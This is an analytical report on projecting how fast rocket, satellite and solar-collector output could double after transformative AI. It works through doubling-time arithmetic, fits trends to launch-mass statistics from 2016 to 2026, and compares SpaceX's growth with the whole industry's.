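# Projecting how fast space hardware output could double after transformative AI, starting from present production data

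## What is being projected, and the arithmetic of doubling times

Projections of space growth after transformative AI estimate how fast the output of rockets, satellites and solar collectors could rise once machines can do all the work that people now do, in factories as well as in offices. The usual method is to take a present-day quantity, such as the tonnes of satellites launched each year, assume a growth rate, and calculate when the quantity would reach a target, which can be enormous. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes a common claim that Dyson swarms and spacecraft near the speed of light will follow within a few years of automated AI research. It adds that almost nobody works out how hard such things are to build.

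A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960 in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*. He meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits" (quoted in *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres*, 2008), not the solid shell people often picture. Later proposals, such as *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), would take the planet Mercury apart for the material.

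Such a project would require an industrial explosion, meaning rapid growth of physical production once robots and AI can build more robots and factories without human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note its publisher labels as rough, describes a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories.

### One year or five

Suppose a factory system can build a complete copy of itself, every copy can do the same, and the target is a trillion times the starting capacity. A trillion is about 2^40, so the system needs about forty doublings. That takes about 40 years if each copy takes one year to build, and about 200 years if each takes five.

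The figure of a trillion comes from Dyson, who argued that population and industry could expand by that factor in about 3,000 years at 1 percent a year, a period he called "quite short". Present-day claims of a few decades use the same arithmetic, and almost all of the difference comes from the growth rate.

### Converting growth rates into doubling times

Sources state growth in three ways, and mixing them up is an easy mistake. The continuous growth rate, *g*, is growth per year when every addition starts contributing at once. The annual multiplier is this year's quantity divided by last year's. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current rate. They convert as follows:

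annual multiplier = e^*g*

doubling time = ln 2 / *g* = 0.693 / *g*

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that an economy with today's American production methods, full automation and factories running around the clock could grow at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year. Dividing 0.693 by 0.59 gives a doubling time of about 1.2 years. The annual multiplier is 1.80, or growth of 80 percent a year. Misreading 0.59 as 59 percent annual growth would give a doubling time of 1.5 years, which adds about 13 years over forty doublings.

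Published statistics usually come as yearly totals, so the conversion runs the other way. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell keeps a running count of everything launched, and Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* puts the payload mass launched worldwide in 2025 at 3,194 tonnes. An earlier copy of Jonathan's Space Pages has 2,539 tonnes for 2024. The multiplier is 1.26, its natural logarithm is 0.23, and the doubling time comes out at 3.0 years. (One pair of years is a thin basis for a trend; it serves here only to show the method.)

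### Why the doubling time matters more than the start

The basic formula is:

time = doubling time × log₂(target / start)

Here log₂ gives the number of doublings between the starting output and the target. The time needed to reach the target is proportional to the doubling time, while doubling the target or halving the starting output adds one doubling. Even a thousandfold error in the starting output changes the count by only about ten doublings, which is ten years if each takes one year and fifty if each takes five.

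Actual estimates of the starting figure differ by far less than that. *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*, by the consultancy BryceTech, estimates that launch providers carried 2.7 million kilograms of spacecraft in 2025, some 15 percent below McDowell's count. The gap is a quarter of a doubling. At a three-year doubling time, it shifts the final date by about nine months, which hardly matters in a projection that runs for decades.

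Growth is similarly insensitive to the amount of support when the existing economy supports a new industry continuously instead of only at the start. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models a fully automated sector that reinvests all its output and also receives a fixed share of GDP every year. If that share is 13 percent, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If the share is 130 times smaller, at 0.1 percent, doubling takes about twelve years.

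A projection still needs a specific target, because the term "Dyson swarm" covers projects of very different sizes. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) models a swarm that uses part of its power to build more of itself and stops growing once it can meet Earth's 2019 energy consumption, roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts. Capturing the Sun's whole output, which Dyson put at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, would require about 44 more doublings of the swarm's power.

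The start and the target must also be quantities of the same kind. McDowell's 3,194 tonnes is a yearly flow, whereas the mass of a finished swarm is an accumulated total. To find when launches from now on add up to a given total, the formula becomes:

time = (1 / *g*) × ln(1 + *g* × total / present annual output)

At the 2024–25 growth rate, annual launch mass would reach a billion tonnes in about 55 years, while the cumulative total would reach a billion tonnes in about 49. Confusing the two causes an error of two doublings here, which is worth correcting but will rarely overturn a conclusion.

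A more serious weakness is that the basic formula holds the doubling time constant. Machines that make more machines do not automatically grow at an ever faster rate. As Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* points out, that requires each doubling to take less time than the one before. When doubling times change, the total time is the sum of the individual doubling times. In the fastest of Binder's main scenarios, energy production takes 2.4 years to double, then 1.4, then 1.1, because the economy first has to shift towards machinery and metals. An eightfold increase therefore takes 4.9 years, compared with about three years if all three doublings happened at the mature rate.

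### Output, stock and replication time

"Doubling time" can refer to the time it takes to double annual output (the machines made in a year) or the stock (all the machines in service). Writers also use it for replication time, the time an automated industrial system needs to build a second system of equal capacity, including all the inputs it makes itself. The three figures are equal when growth is steady and exponential and every factory does nothing except copy itself. Otherwise they can differ widely.

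| Case | Annual output doubles in | Stock doubles in | Replication time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that only copy themselves, once a year, and never wear out | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| The same factories, giving half their time to satellites | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| A human-staffed plant adding 100 machines a year to a stock of 100 | never | 1 year, then 2, then 4 | none |
| Industrial robots worldwide, at 2025 growth rates | 6.6 years | 8.0 years | none |

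The last row uses figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. Its *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) reports that factories installed 11 percent more industrial robots in 2025 than the year before, while the number in operation grew by 9 percent, to 5 million. These robots have no replication time because they do not build their successors without people.

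The two measures differed more in 2024. Installations came to 542,000, which IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) puts 2 percent below the 2022 peak. The stock still grew by 9 percent, to 4,664,000, according to I-Connect007's copy of that release. Projecting from the stock would have given a doubling time of eight years, even though output was stagnant. Forethought's figure of six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots also refers to the stock.

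Retirement complicates the arithmetic for satellites. At the end of 2025, according to a count by McDowell reported in Aviation Week, 14,300 active payloads were in space, two-thirds of them in SpaceX's Starlink internet network, and SpaceX had already retired most of its V1.0 Starlink satellites. Launches that year carried 4,526 payloads, nearly a third of the active total. If satellites last five years and a company launches the same number every year, its fleet stops growing once it equals five years of launches, and all further production replaces retired satellites.

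Output can also double much faster than any factory can copy itself if managers switch existing plants to a new product. In Binder's model of the transition, machinery and metal production double within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. We can't infer much about the tenth doubling from such a burst, because by then no idle or convertible plants are left.

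The doubling time implied by a replication time depends on when new machines start work. If a copy starts work only when it is complete, capacity doubles once per replication time. If each machine starts work as soon as it leaves the line, early machines help to build later ones, and the doubling time falls to 0.69 of the replication time. Forethought's rough method divides the value of a factory's physical capital by the value the factory adds in a year. (The fraction is inverted in the note's summary table but correct in its worked example.) For American manufacturing in 2022, the result is about 2.1 years, which Forethought treats as the doubling time. If new machines started work immediately, the doubling time would fall to 1.4 years.

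Popular accounts often use the build time of a single product instead of replication time. Source notes for a video by the science channel Kurzgesagt count about 60 doublings until solar panels surround the Sun, and conclude that the work could be finished in a decade if a collector takes a month to build. Replication time, however, is the time it takes to double the mines, refineries, launchers and factories needed to produce the collectors. If that takes a year, 60 doublings take 60 years.

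### Growth from demand and growth from self-reproduction

The present three-year doubling in launched mass has a different cause from the growth that post-AI models describe. Extending the current trend and assuming that AI makes it somewhat faster is therefore a flawed way to project growth after transformative AI.

Launches are rising today because customers want satellite services and investors pay for more satellites. BryceTech attributes 85 percent of the spacecraft launched in 2025 to SpaceX, and its report linked the year's growth to small communications satellites, according to Via Satellite (2026). SpaceX increasingly puts its own network ahead of other companies' payloads, according to CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, so the world total now depends heavily on one firm's broadband business. *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally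 as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%* (Keith, 2026) reports 1.6 million new subscribers in the third quarter of 2026 and a 91 percent rise in revenue from companies and governments. This growth may be limited, since CNA notes that average monthly revenue per subscriber has fallen from $99 in 2023 to $69 as Starlink moves into poorer markets. Satellites also compete for SpaceX's money with AI, which took $16.4 billion of the quarter's $19.6 billion in capital spending.

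The speed at which a rocket factory could build another rocket factory has almost no effect on how fast space hardware output grows today. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) explains why the same is true of the whole economy. Extra factories would be useless today because nobody would be free to staff them. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Once robots can do the work, factories can produce their own workforce along with everything else, and growth is limited by how fast the whole system can copy itself. Economists can calculate this limit as the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady growth an economy's production methods allow if all output is reinvested.

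The present growth rate does not set a lower or upper limit on growth after transformative AI. A small industry can outgrow the economy around it for years by drawing in steel, engineers and capital from elsewhere, and it can stall even when its factories could make more. Today's data directly supply only the starting level, the input to which the formula is least sensitive, so the doubling time has to come from other evidence.

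Demand may still limit growth, however. In the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader asked who would be "buying a car every other day" in an economy that doubled every month. Another answered that automated factories could keep expanding without consumers, and that arms races or ideological projects could absorb any amount of output. The first reader thought these were special scenarios, far from ordinary economics. Binder's reply to the general worry is that rivals would reinvest heavily to keep up with each other, and that an economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months.

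That answers the objection better for industry in general than for space. A Von Neumann rate is the fastest growth that production methods permit. Sustaining it in orbit for forty doublings also requires someone who wants a trillionfold expansion there. Projections that use the maximum rate all the way to a Dyson swarm assume such a builder, usually without discussing the assumption.

The first step in the projection is to measure growth in the mass launched to orbit and decide whether SpaceX or the whole industry is the right baseline. The next is to examine falling costs and the labour that goes into rockets and satellites, which affect how much automation could save. Replication time is then estimated from present-day factories and adjusted for better technology, and economy-wide growth is converted into growth of space hardware. The later stages cover factories that run on materials found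 in space, then Mercury and the swarm, and then other stars, where travel speed eventually replaces replication as the limit. The last step is to change the assumptions one at a time to see which moves the date most.

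## Measuring growth in the mass launched to orbit

There are two usable counts of the mass launched each year, but operators often don't disclose what their satellites weigh. McDowell (2020) warns that the sizes and masses in his catalogue are frequently estimates, and BryceTech also estimates undisclosed masses.

### What each count includes

Both counts cover spacecraft in all orbits and leave out the upper stages that carry them. Neither adjusts for the larger rocket needed to send a tonne to a high orbit rather than a low one. BryceTech includes spacecraft lost in failed launches. McDowell treats the Space Shuttle orbiters as payloads, which inflates his totals for the years they flew.

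Sources also differ on whether to count Starship, the very large reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing. McDowell's 329 launch attempts for 2025 include three Starship tests that came close to orbit, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026). BryceTech counts 325 launches. *SpaceX, China drive new record for orbital launches in 2025* (Foust, 2026) leaves Starship out and gives 324.

The tonnages disagree more. For 2024, SatNews (2025) gives 1.9 million kilograms, BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2024 Year in Review* has 2.17 million, and McDowell's count comes to 2.54 million, a third above the lowest. Even McDowell's own tabulations differ: his annual report, as Aviation Week quotes it, has American payloads at 2,921 tons in 2025, while Jonathan's Space Pages has 2,712 tonnes. (By coincidence, 2,712 tonnes is also BryceTech's total for the whole world that year.)

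Growth rates are less sensitive to these differences. If one count is always 15 percent higher than another, both grow at the same rate. BryceTech's total grew by 25 percent in 2025 and McDowell's by 26 percent. For 2024, Space Foundation's *The Space Report 2024 Q4 Shows Record Annual Launches* (2025) reports growth of 40 percent, compared with about 46 percent in the BryceTech series below.

### A ten-year series

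*Smallsats by the Numbers 2026* (BryceTech, 2026) charts the total mass launched each year from 2016 to 2025 but doesn't print most of the totals. They can be calculated from its other charts by multiplying the number of small satellites (those up to 1,200 kg) by their average mass, then dividing by their share of all mass launched. In 2023, for example, 2,860 small satellites averaging 396 kg came to 1,133 tonnes. That was 76 percent of the total, so the total was about 1,490 tonnes.

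The table uses this method up to 2023 and BryceTech's published totals after that. The ten yearly figures add up to within 0.2 percent of BryceTech's stated total for the decade, 10,187 tonnes. The 2016 figure is the least certain, because rounding in the 5 percent share alone could change it by 10 percent.

| Year | Mass launched (tonnes) | Natural log | Launches | Tonnes per launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
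| 2016 | 352 | 5.86 | 85 | 4.1 |
| 2017 | 385 | 5.95 | 90 | 4.3 |
| 2018 | 372 | 5.92 | 114 | 3.3 |
| 2019 | 405 | 6.00 | 102 | 4.0 |
| 2020 | 551 | 6.31 | 114 | 4.8 |
| 2021 | 734 | 6.60 | 146 | 5.0 |
| 2022 | 1,029 | 6.94 | 186 | 5.5 |
| 2023 | 1,490 | 7.31 | 221 | 6.7 |
| 2024 | 2,171 | 7.68 | 259 | 8.4 |
| 2025 | 2,712 | 7.91 | 325 | 8.3 |
| 2026, first half | 1,380 | – | 153 | 9.0 |

Launches rose 3.8-fold over the decade while the average load doubled, so about two-thirds of the growth in mass launched, on a logarithmic scale, came from more frequent launches.

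According to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026) and *Bryce Briefing 2026 Q1* (2026), the mass launched to orbit was 18 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier and 2 percent lower in the second, so the first half was up 6 percent. McDowell's running total for 2026, 2,121 tonnes, doesn't suggest a boom either. Jonathan's Space Pages lists 226 launch attempts so far, so the average is 9.4 tonnes per attempt, compared with 9.7 in 2025.

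### Fitting a doubling time

Exponential growth becomes a straight line once each year's mass is replaced by its natural logarithm, *y*. The slope of the best-fitting line is the continuous growth rate:

*g* = Σ(*t* − mean *t*)(*y* − mean *y*) / Σ(*t* − mean *t*)²

For the seven years from 2019 to 2025, the numerator is 9.15 and the denominator is 28, so *g* = 0.327 and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.327 = 2.1 years. The standard error of the slope is the typical scatter of the points around the line (0.042) divided by the square root of 28, which is 0.008. The 95 percent range for the doubling time is therefore 2.0 to 2.3 years.

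The choice of start year affects the estimated doubling time more than the scatter in the data does. A fit starting in 2016, before the surge, gives 2.8 years, with a range of 2.3 to 3.6. A fit starting in 2022, during the surge, gives 2.1 years again. Starting decades earlier would remove most of the measured growth. An older copy of Jonathan's Space Pages implies that all payloads launched by the end of 2024 weighed about 40,400 tonnes in total. Subtracting the mass launched since 2016 leaves an average of more than 500 tonnes a year for the earlier period, which is more than rockets carried in any year from 2016 to 2019 by BryceTech's count. The shuttle orbiters account for some of that, but launched mass clearly had no steady exponential trend before about 2019.

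Large-scale launches of broadband satellites into low orbit began in 2019. These satellites made up 8 percent of the mass launched that year and 79 percent in 2025. A fit to the mass of everything else over the same ten years gives a doubling time of about 13 years.

The narrow error range for 2019–2025 is therefore misleading, because it measures how closely past points follow a line and doesn't allow for the trend changing. Extending that fit by one year gives 3,900 tonnes for 2026, with a 95 percent range of roughly 3,400 to 4,500. If the mass launched increases from the first half of the year to the second by as much as it did in 2025, the actual total will be about 2,900 tonnes.

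BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches Q2 2026* (2026) treats the weak second quarter as a modest fluctuation and attributes it to the schedules of a handful of satellite constellations. That may well be right, but if a few companies' schedules can flatten the growth curve for half a year, they could also have made it steeper before then.

### Ten and twenty years ahead

The next table projects the mass launched to orbit at each growth rate, starting from the 2,712 tonnes launched in 2025. The last column assumes that Starship carries all of it, at 150 tonnes a flight.

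| Growth measured over | Doubling time | Tonnes in 2035 | Tonnes in 2045 | Flights in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 2.1 years | 71,000 | 1,900,000 | 12,500 |
| 2016–2025 | 2.8 years | 32,000 | 370,000 | 2,400 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 3.1 years | 25,000 | 230,000 | 1,500 |
| First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 11 years | 5,100 | 9,500 | 63 |

The projections for 2045 differ by a factor of 200, so a twenty-year extrapolation is nearly worthless as a forecast. The spread matters less when an extrapolation is used to set the starting level for growth after transformative AI, because the highest and lowest figures for 2035 are less than four doublings apart.

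### Limits that could bend the curve

The first limit on flights is legal. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), American regulators cap Starship at 145 launches a year across its approved sites, or about 22,000 tonnes a year at 150 tonnes per launch. The faster fit passes this level in 2032 and the slower one in 2034. Forethought expects the cap to rise because two executive orders in 2025 told agencies to speed up or drop environmental reviews for launches, but says a hundredfold increase could provoke political opposition.

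The top row's 12,500 flights in 2045 come to 34 a day. If each ship lasted 25 flights, factories would have to build 500 a year. That would be a large industry but a conceivable one, since Boeing now builds only slightly fewer 737 airliners a year.

Fuel is a weaker constraint. Forethought estimates that a Starship carries 4,500 tonnes of liquid oxygen and methane, or 30 tonnes for every tonne of payload. Those 12,500 flights would burn 56 million tonnes a year. About a fifth of that is methane, which is well under 1 percent of the world's current natural gas production.

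The atmospheric limit is harder to assess. Rocket exhaust puts water vapour and soot into the stratosphere, and satellites in low orbit leave metal particles when they burn up. If satellites last five years, those retired in 2035 would be the ones launched in 2030, about 9,000 to 14,000 tonnes on the two long fits. Meteoroids bring in roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, by the usual estimates. The effect on the ozone layer is uncertain, but matching the inflow from meteoroids would give regulators a reason to limit launches long before fuel ran short.

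Demand could limit growth sooner than any of these. OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* estimates the launch market at $12–16 billion in 2025, but notes that most launch companies publish neither prices nor revenue. Dividing that estimate by BryceTech's tonnage gives roughly $4,400–5,900 per kilogram. At those prices, launching 71,000 tonnes in 2035 would cost $310–420 billion, nearly as much as the whole space economy as reported in Ex Terra JSC's *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion*. Growth at the rate of the faster fit would therefore require much cheaper launches and new uses for satellites. Governments also reserve many of their payloads for domestic rockets, according to the OECD, so part of the market won't move to the cheapest rocket.

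### Why an S-shaped curve fits equally well

Growth that runs into a limit often follows a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off at a ceiling *K*:

mass = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*r* is the early growth rate, and *t*₀ is the year in which mass reaches half the ceiling *K*. The growth rate at any moment is *r* × (1 − mass / *K*). When mass is 1 percent of the ceiling, growth is only 1 percent slower than a pure exponential, and no launch statistics are accurate enough to detect the difference.

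The data for 2019–2025 cannot rule out a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 tonnes, which fits almost as well as an exponential. The logistic curve typically misses a year's total by about 4 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for the exponential. BryceTech's revisions to its data are as large as these errors. *Global Orbital Space Launches Q3 2025* (BryceTech, 2025) put the mass launched that quarter at 616,301 kg, and BryceTech later raised the figure by 4 percent. Yet the logistic curve reaches only 9,400 tonnes in 2035, when the exponential reaches 71,000.

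The slowdown since 2024 could mean that the mass launched to orbit is approaching a ceiling. It could also be a pause between two products, as broadband satellites on Falcon 9, SpaceX's current main rocket, give way to something heavier on Starship. Foust suggests that future growth may depend on different factors from those behind the recent surge. A second S-curve could begin before the first has flattened, and a ceiling fitted to broadband launches would not predict the height of the second curve.

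### Flight rates for orbital data centres

Computing in orbit is the leading candidate for that second curve. In early 2026, SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. If each satellite lasted five years, keeping a million in service would require launching 200,000 a year, 44 times the number of payloads launched in 2025.

Forethought sketches a slow and a fast path, both without transformative AI, and says it is especially uncertain about them. The table compares the paths' assumptions with SpaceX's record and stated plans.

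| | Achieved | SpaceX target | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between flights of one vehicle | 9 days at best, with Falcon | 8 hours | 6 days | 1 day |
| Flights a year | 165 by Falcon 9 and 5 Starship tests in 2025 | – | 1,095 in 2031 | over 10,000 in 2028 |
| Starships built | – | about 365 a year | 18 in all by 2031 | at least 48 by early 2028 |
| Computing power in orbit | small test satellites | – | about 4 GW in 2031 | up to 100 GW by the end of 2030 |

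By early 2026 Starship had flown 11 times, and SpaceX had caught and reflown a booster. It had neither caught nor reflown the upper stage, the part that reaches orbit. Forethought also cites a rise from about 25 Falcon 9 rockets in 2020 to 165 in 2025 as evidence of how fast production can grow. Those 165 are flights, as Aviation Week's count confirms, and most of them reused old boosters, so the rise reflects more frequent launches and is weak evidence of how fast SpaceX can build rockets.

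Even the slow path requires much faster growth than the trend. At 150 tonnes per flight, 1,095 launches would carry 164,000 tonnes in 2031, compared with the 12,000 to 19,000 tonnes projected by the two long fits. Annual mass would have to double every year from 2025 onwards. On the fast path, it would have to double every four months.

The slow path would also require each ship to fly many times, since 18 ships making 1,095 flights in a year would average 61 flights each. Forethought puts the record for a Falcon at 33 reuses and the typical number at about 15, and its cost estimates assume 10 flights per ship in the middle case and 25 in the optimistic one. At 25 flights each, the 18 ships would wear out after 450 launches, having carried about 68,000 tonnes.

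## Choosing between one company's growth and the whole industry's

A projection can start from SpaceX's growth or from the whole world's, and a simple identity links the two. If each firm has a share *s* of the industry's output at the start of a year and then grows by *g*, the industry's growth *G* is the share-weighted average:

*G* = *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*g*ₙ

The industry's growth rate is the average of its firms' growth rates, weighted by each firm's share of starting output. This is because the tonnes a firm adds, divided by the industry's starting total, equal its starting share times its growth rate. Doubling times don't average this way, so the industry's doubling time has to be calculated from the averaged growth rate.

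Suppose one firm grows 60 percent a year while the rest of the industry stands still. If the firm has 20 percent of output, it raises the industry's total by 0.20 × 60 = 12 percent a year, and at that rate the total doubles in 6.1 years. If it has 80 percent, it raises the total by 48 percent a year, and at that rate the total doubles in 1.8 years. The firm takes about six years to grow from 20 to 80 percent of output.

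| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's | Leader's share | Growth of the total over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 12% |
| 2 | 51 | 80 | 39% | 23% |
| 4 | 131 | 80 | 62% | 37% |
| 6 | 336 | 80 | 81% | 48% |

The industry's growth rate quadruples in the table, even though no firm's growth rate changes. Someone who saw only the totals could easily mistake this for accelerating technology. With continuous rates, *G* rises at *g*² × *s* × (1 − *s*), which is greatest when the leader produces half the output and close to zero when it produces nearly all of it.

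A firm can grow by enlarging the market or by taking customers from rivals, and the leader may be running out of customers to take. A firm that started with a 20 percent share and grew 60 percent a year only by taking customers would have the whole market in 3.4 years and then stop growing. Going from 20 to 80 percent of a market gives a firm two doublings, but going from 80 to 100 percent gives it only a third of one. The industry's growth rate is therefore closest to the leader's when the leader has little share left to take.

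### SpaceX and the rest of the world

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, gives the payload mass SpaceX has put into orbit. Subtracting that from BryceTech's world totals gives the payload mass everyone else has launched.

| Tonnes | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's own payloads, mostly Starlink | 1,005 | 1,418 | 1,901 |
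| Customers' payloads on SpaceX rockets | 205 | 282 | 312 |
| SpaceX total (as reported, rounded) | 1,210 | 1,699 | 2,213 |
| Everyone else | 280 | 472 | 499 |
| SpaceX's share | 81% | 78% | 82% |

In 2025, SpaceX's tonnage grew by 30 percent and the rest of the industry's by 6 percent. Weighted by 2024 shares, those rates average to 25 percent growth for the whole industry. SpaceX supplied 95 percent of the added tonnes.

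The figures for everyone else are the least reliable, because each is a small difference between two large numbers from separate counts. An error of 2 percent in the world total would change the 2025 figure by about a tenth, so the apparent 69 percent jump in 2024 is somewhat doubtful. SpaceX claims more than 80 percent of the world's launched mass in every year since 2023, but BryceTech's 2024 total doesn't quite support that.

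McDowell's count, which divides the mass by country, gives a different picture of 2025. Comparing Jonathan's Space Pages with an older copy shows that American payload mass grew by about 25 percent and everyone else's by 33 percent, from 361 to 482 tonnes. These groups seem to be based on who owns the satellite rather than who launched it, since McDowell credits the United States with 3,720 payloads in 2025, fewer than the 3,854 spacecraft BryceTech counts for SpaceX launches alone. A European satellite on a Falcon rocket would then count as European, so whether the rest of the world is catching up depends partly on how satellites are assigned to countries.

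SpaceX gained most of its share before 2023. It had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total by the end of March 2026, and subtracting its launches since the start of 2023 leaves roughly 1,700 tonnes for all earlier years. The world launched about 3,800 tonnes from 2016 to 2022, so SpaceX's share in that period was at most 45 percent. The rest of the industry combined averaged at least 300 tonnes a year over the same period and launched about 280 in 2023. The example in which the leader grows fast and the rest stay flat is therefore a fair description of the industry up to 2023.

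From 2023 to 2025, SpaceX's share of the world's payload mass hardly changed, and both its tonnage and the world's grew fast enough to double every 2.3 years. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has forecast that the company will carry more than 95 percent of the world's payload mass once Starship flies often, and perhaps 98 percent in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable. Even if he is right, a rise from 82 to 98 percent would give SpaceX only a quarter of a doubling more than the industry as a whole.

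Most of SpaceX's share comes from launching its own satellites. Excluding those, the world launched 811 tonnes in 2025, and SpaceX carried 38 percent of that. It could still win customers from other rockets, except for the payloads that governments reserve for domestic ones. But even if it took over all the mass that other rockets carried, it would gain only about 500 tonnes a year, roughly what it added in 2025.

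Growth in early 2026 also depended on one firm. SpaceX's first-quarter tonnage rose 24 percent from a year earlier, while BryceTech's world total rose 18 percent. If SpaceX had 80 percent of the mass in early 2025, everyone else's tonnage must have shrunk by about 4 percent.

### Doubling times for satellites, upper stages and engines

Total tonnage combines the output of several production lines, which have grown at very different rates.

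| Output | Figures used | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's own payloads, by mass | 1,005 t in 2023, 1,901 t in 2025 | 2.2 years |
| Spacecraft worldwide, by number | 54% more in 2025 than in 2024 | 1.6 years |
| Falcon upper stages | 96 flown in 2023, 165 in 2025 | 2.6 years |
| Falcon upper stages, latest quarter | 36 flown in the first quarter of 2025, 40 a year later | 6.6 years |
| Merlin engines for the first stage | about 95 a year in 2014–17, about 70 a year in 2017–26 | none (output fell) |
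| Raptor engines | one every two days in mid-2021, one a day about late 2022 | about 1.5 years |

The mass of SpaceX's own payloads is a reasonable stand-in for the satellites it builds, because every satellite flies once. Counting satellites instead can mislead. The number of spacecraft rose 54 percent (Via Satellite, *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025*, 2026), more than double the rise in mass, because the average spacecraft went from roughly 740 kg to 600 kg.

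SpaceX throws away the upper stage of every Falcon it launches, so the number of launches equals the number of upper stages used. Stockpiling could make production differ from this number, but stockpiles seem to be small. The Silicon Graybeard (2022), a blog, reported that SpaceX finished its 200th Falcon 9 upper stage in November 2022, when Falcon rockets had flown 188 times, a difference of only about a dozen stages.

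The Merlin figures come from a July 2026 SpaceX announcement, as relayed in BASENOR's *SpaceX Builds Its 1,000th Merlin 1D Engine for Falcon* (2026). SpaceX built its 100th first-stage Merlin 1D by October 2014, its 400th by December 2017 and its 1,000th by mid-2026. BASENOR, which sells accessories for Tesla cars, links the last 600 engines to the rise in Falcon launches, but the dates show that average annual engine output was about a quarter lower after December 2017 than between the first two milestones.

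SpaceX's Raptor engine powers Starship. Tesla Oracle's *SpaceX ramps up Raptor engine production* (2021) quotes Musk saying in June 2021 that SpaceX was making one every 48 hours. Interesting Engineering later reported a rate of one a day, apparently in late 2022.

SpaceX's targets don't belong in this table. SpaceX aims eventually to launch about a million tonnes a year for orbital data centres, and Musk has suggested building 100 or more Starships a year, according to Kowatek's *SpaceX is superb at reusing boosters, but how about building upper stages?*. A million tonnes is nearly nine doublings above the company's 2025 figure. The goal has no target date, so it implies no growth rate, though SpaceX would reach it in about 2046 at the 2023–25 rate.

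### How reuse separates launches from production

In 2025, 157 of SpaceX's 165 Falcon launches used boosters that had already flown, so the company needed eight new ones. In the first quarter of 2026, it needed one new booster for 40 launches. Each Falcon 9 booster has nine Merlin engines, so without reuse, the 2025 launches would have required nearly 1,500 first-stage Merlins, whereas SpaceX has been building about 70 a year.

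When a fleet is in a steady state, with new boosters just replacing worn-out ones, the relation is:

boosters built per year = launches per year / flights per booster

A company that launches 80 times a year and gets 10 flights from each booster must build eight boosters a year. If it doubles its launches to 160 and gets 20 flights from each booster, it launches twice the mass but still builds eight boosters a year.

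Going from one flight per booster to 20 lets launches double 4.3 times without any increase in booster production. Once boosters stop lasting longer, production has to grow as fast as launches do. SpaceX is still extending booster life. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches Falcon 9 rocket on record-breaking 36th flight* (2026) describes a booster that had flown 36 times by July. Going from 36 flights per booster to 72 would allow one more doubling.

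SpaceX discards the upper stage of its Falcon rockets, so each launch needs a new vacuum version of the Merlin engine. Output of that engine has risen in step with launches, while output of the first-stage version has fallen. SpaceX intends to reuse Starship's upper stage as well as its first stage. If that works, launches will become an even poorer measure of how many rockets the company builds.

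Mass launched is a fair measure of satellite production, but it overstates growth in rocket production, which is what has to double in any model where factories copy themselves.

### Growth rates that look faster than they are

Very small starting numbers produce very high growth rates. SpaceX's Starship test in July 2026 released 20 of the newest Starlink satellites, according to Fortune (2026), and the company expects one Starship to carry up to 60. If a full load flew a month after the test, the number released per flight would triple in that month, a doubling time of 19 days. The share-weighting formula is a useful check, because a product that makes up 0.1 percent of the industry's output adds only 0.2 percent to the total when it triples.

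Choosing the fastest firm after seeing the results also exaggerates growth. If 20 firms each have expected growth of 25 percent a year, with random variation of 20 percentage points (one standard deviation), the fastest will typically grow by about 62 percent. Its lead is due to chance, so its expected growth next year is still 25 percent.

SpaceX has led for too long for luck to be the whole explanation, but choosing it from the two dozen or so launch companies operating today still relies partly on hindsight. A fairer test is to pick a firm using data up to a certain date and measure only its growth after that. Someone who picked SpaceX at the end of 2023 would have seen growth in its tonnage slow from 40 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025 and 24 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, though even the last rate is fast.

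New products also grow quickly while a company fills its factory or completes its first fleet, but the growth often stops once that is done. SpaceX began launching satellites that connect directly to mobile phones in January 2024. It had about 360 in orbit a year later and about 650 by March 2026. The fleet grew by 80 percent over the last 14 or 15 months of that period, but the number added per year was about a third lower than in the first year.

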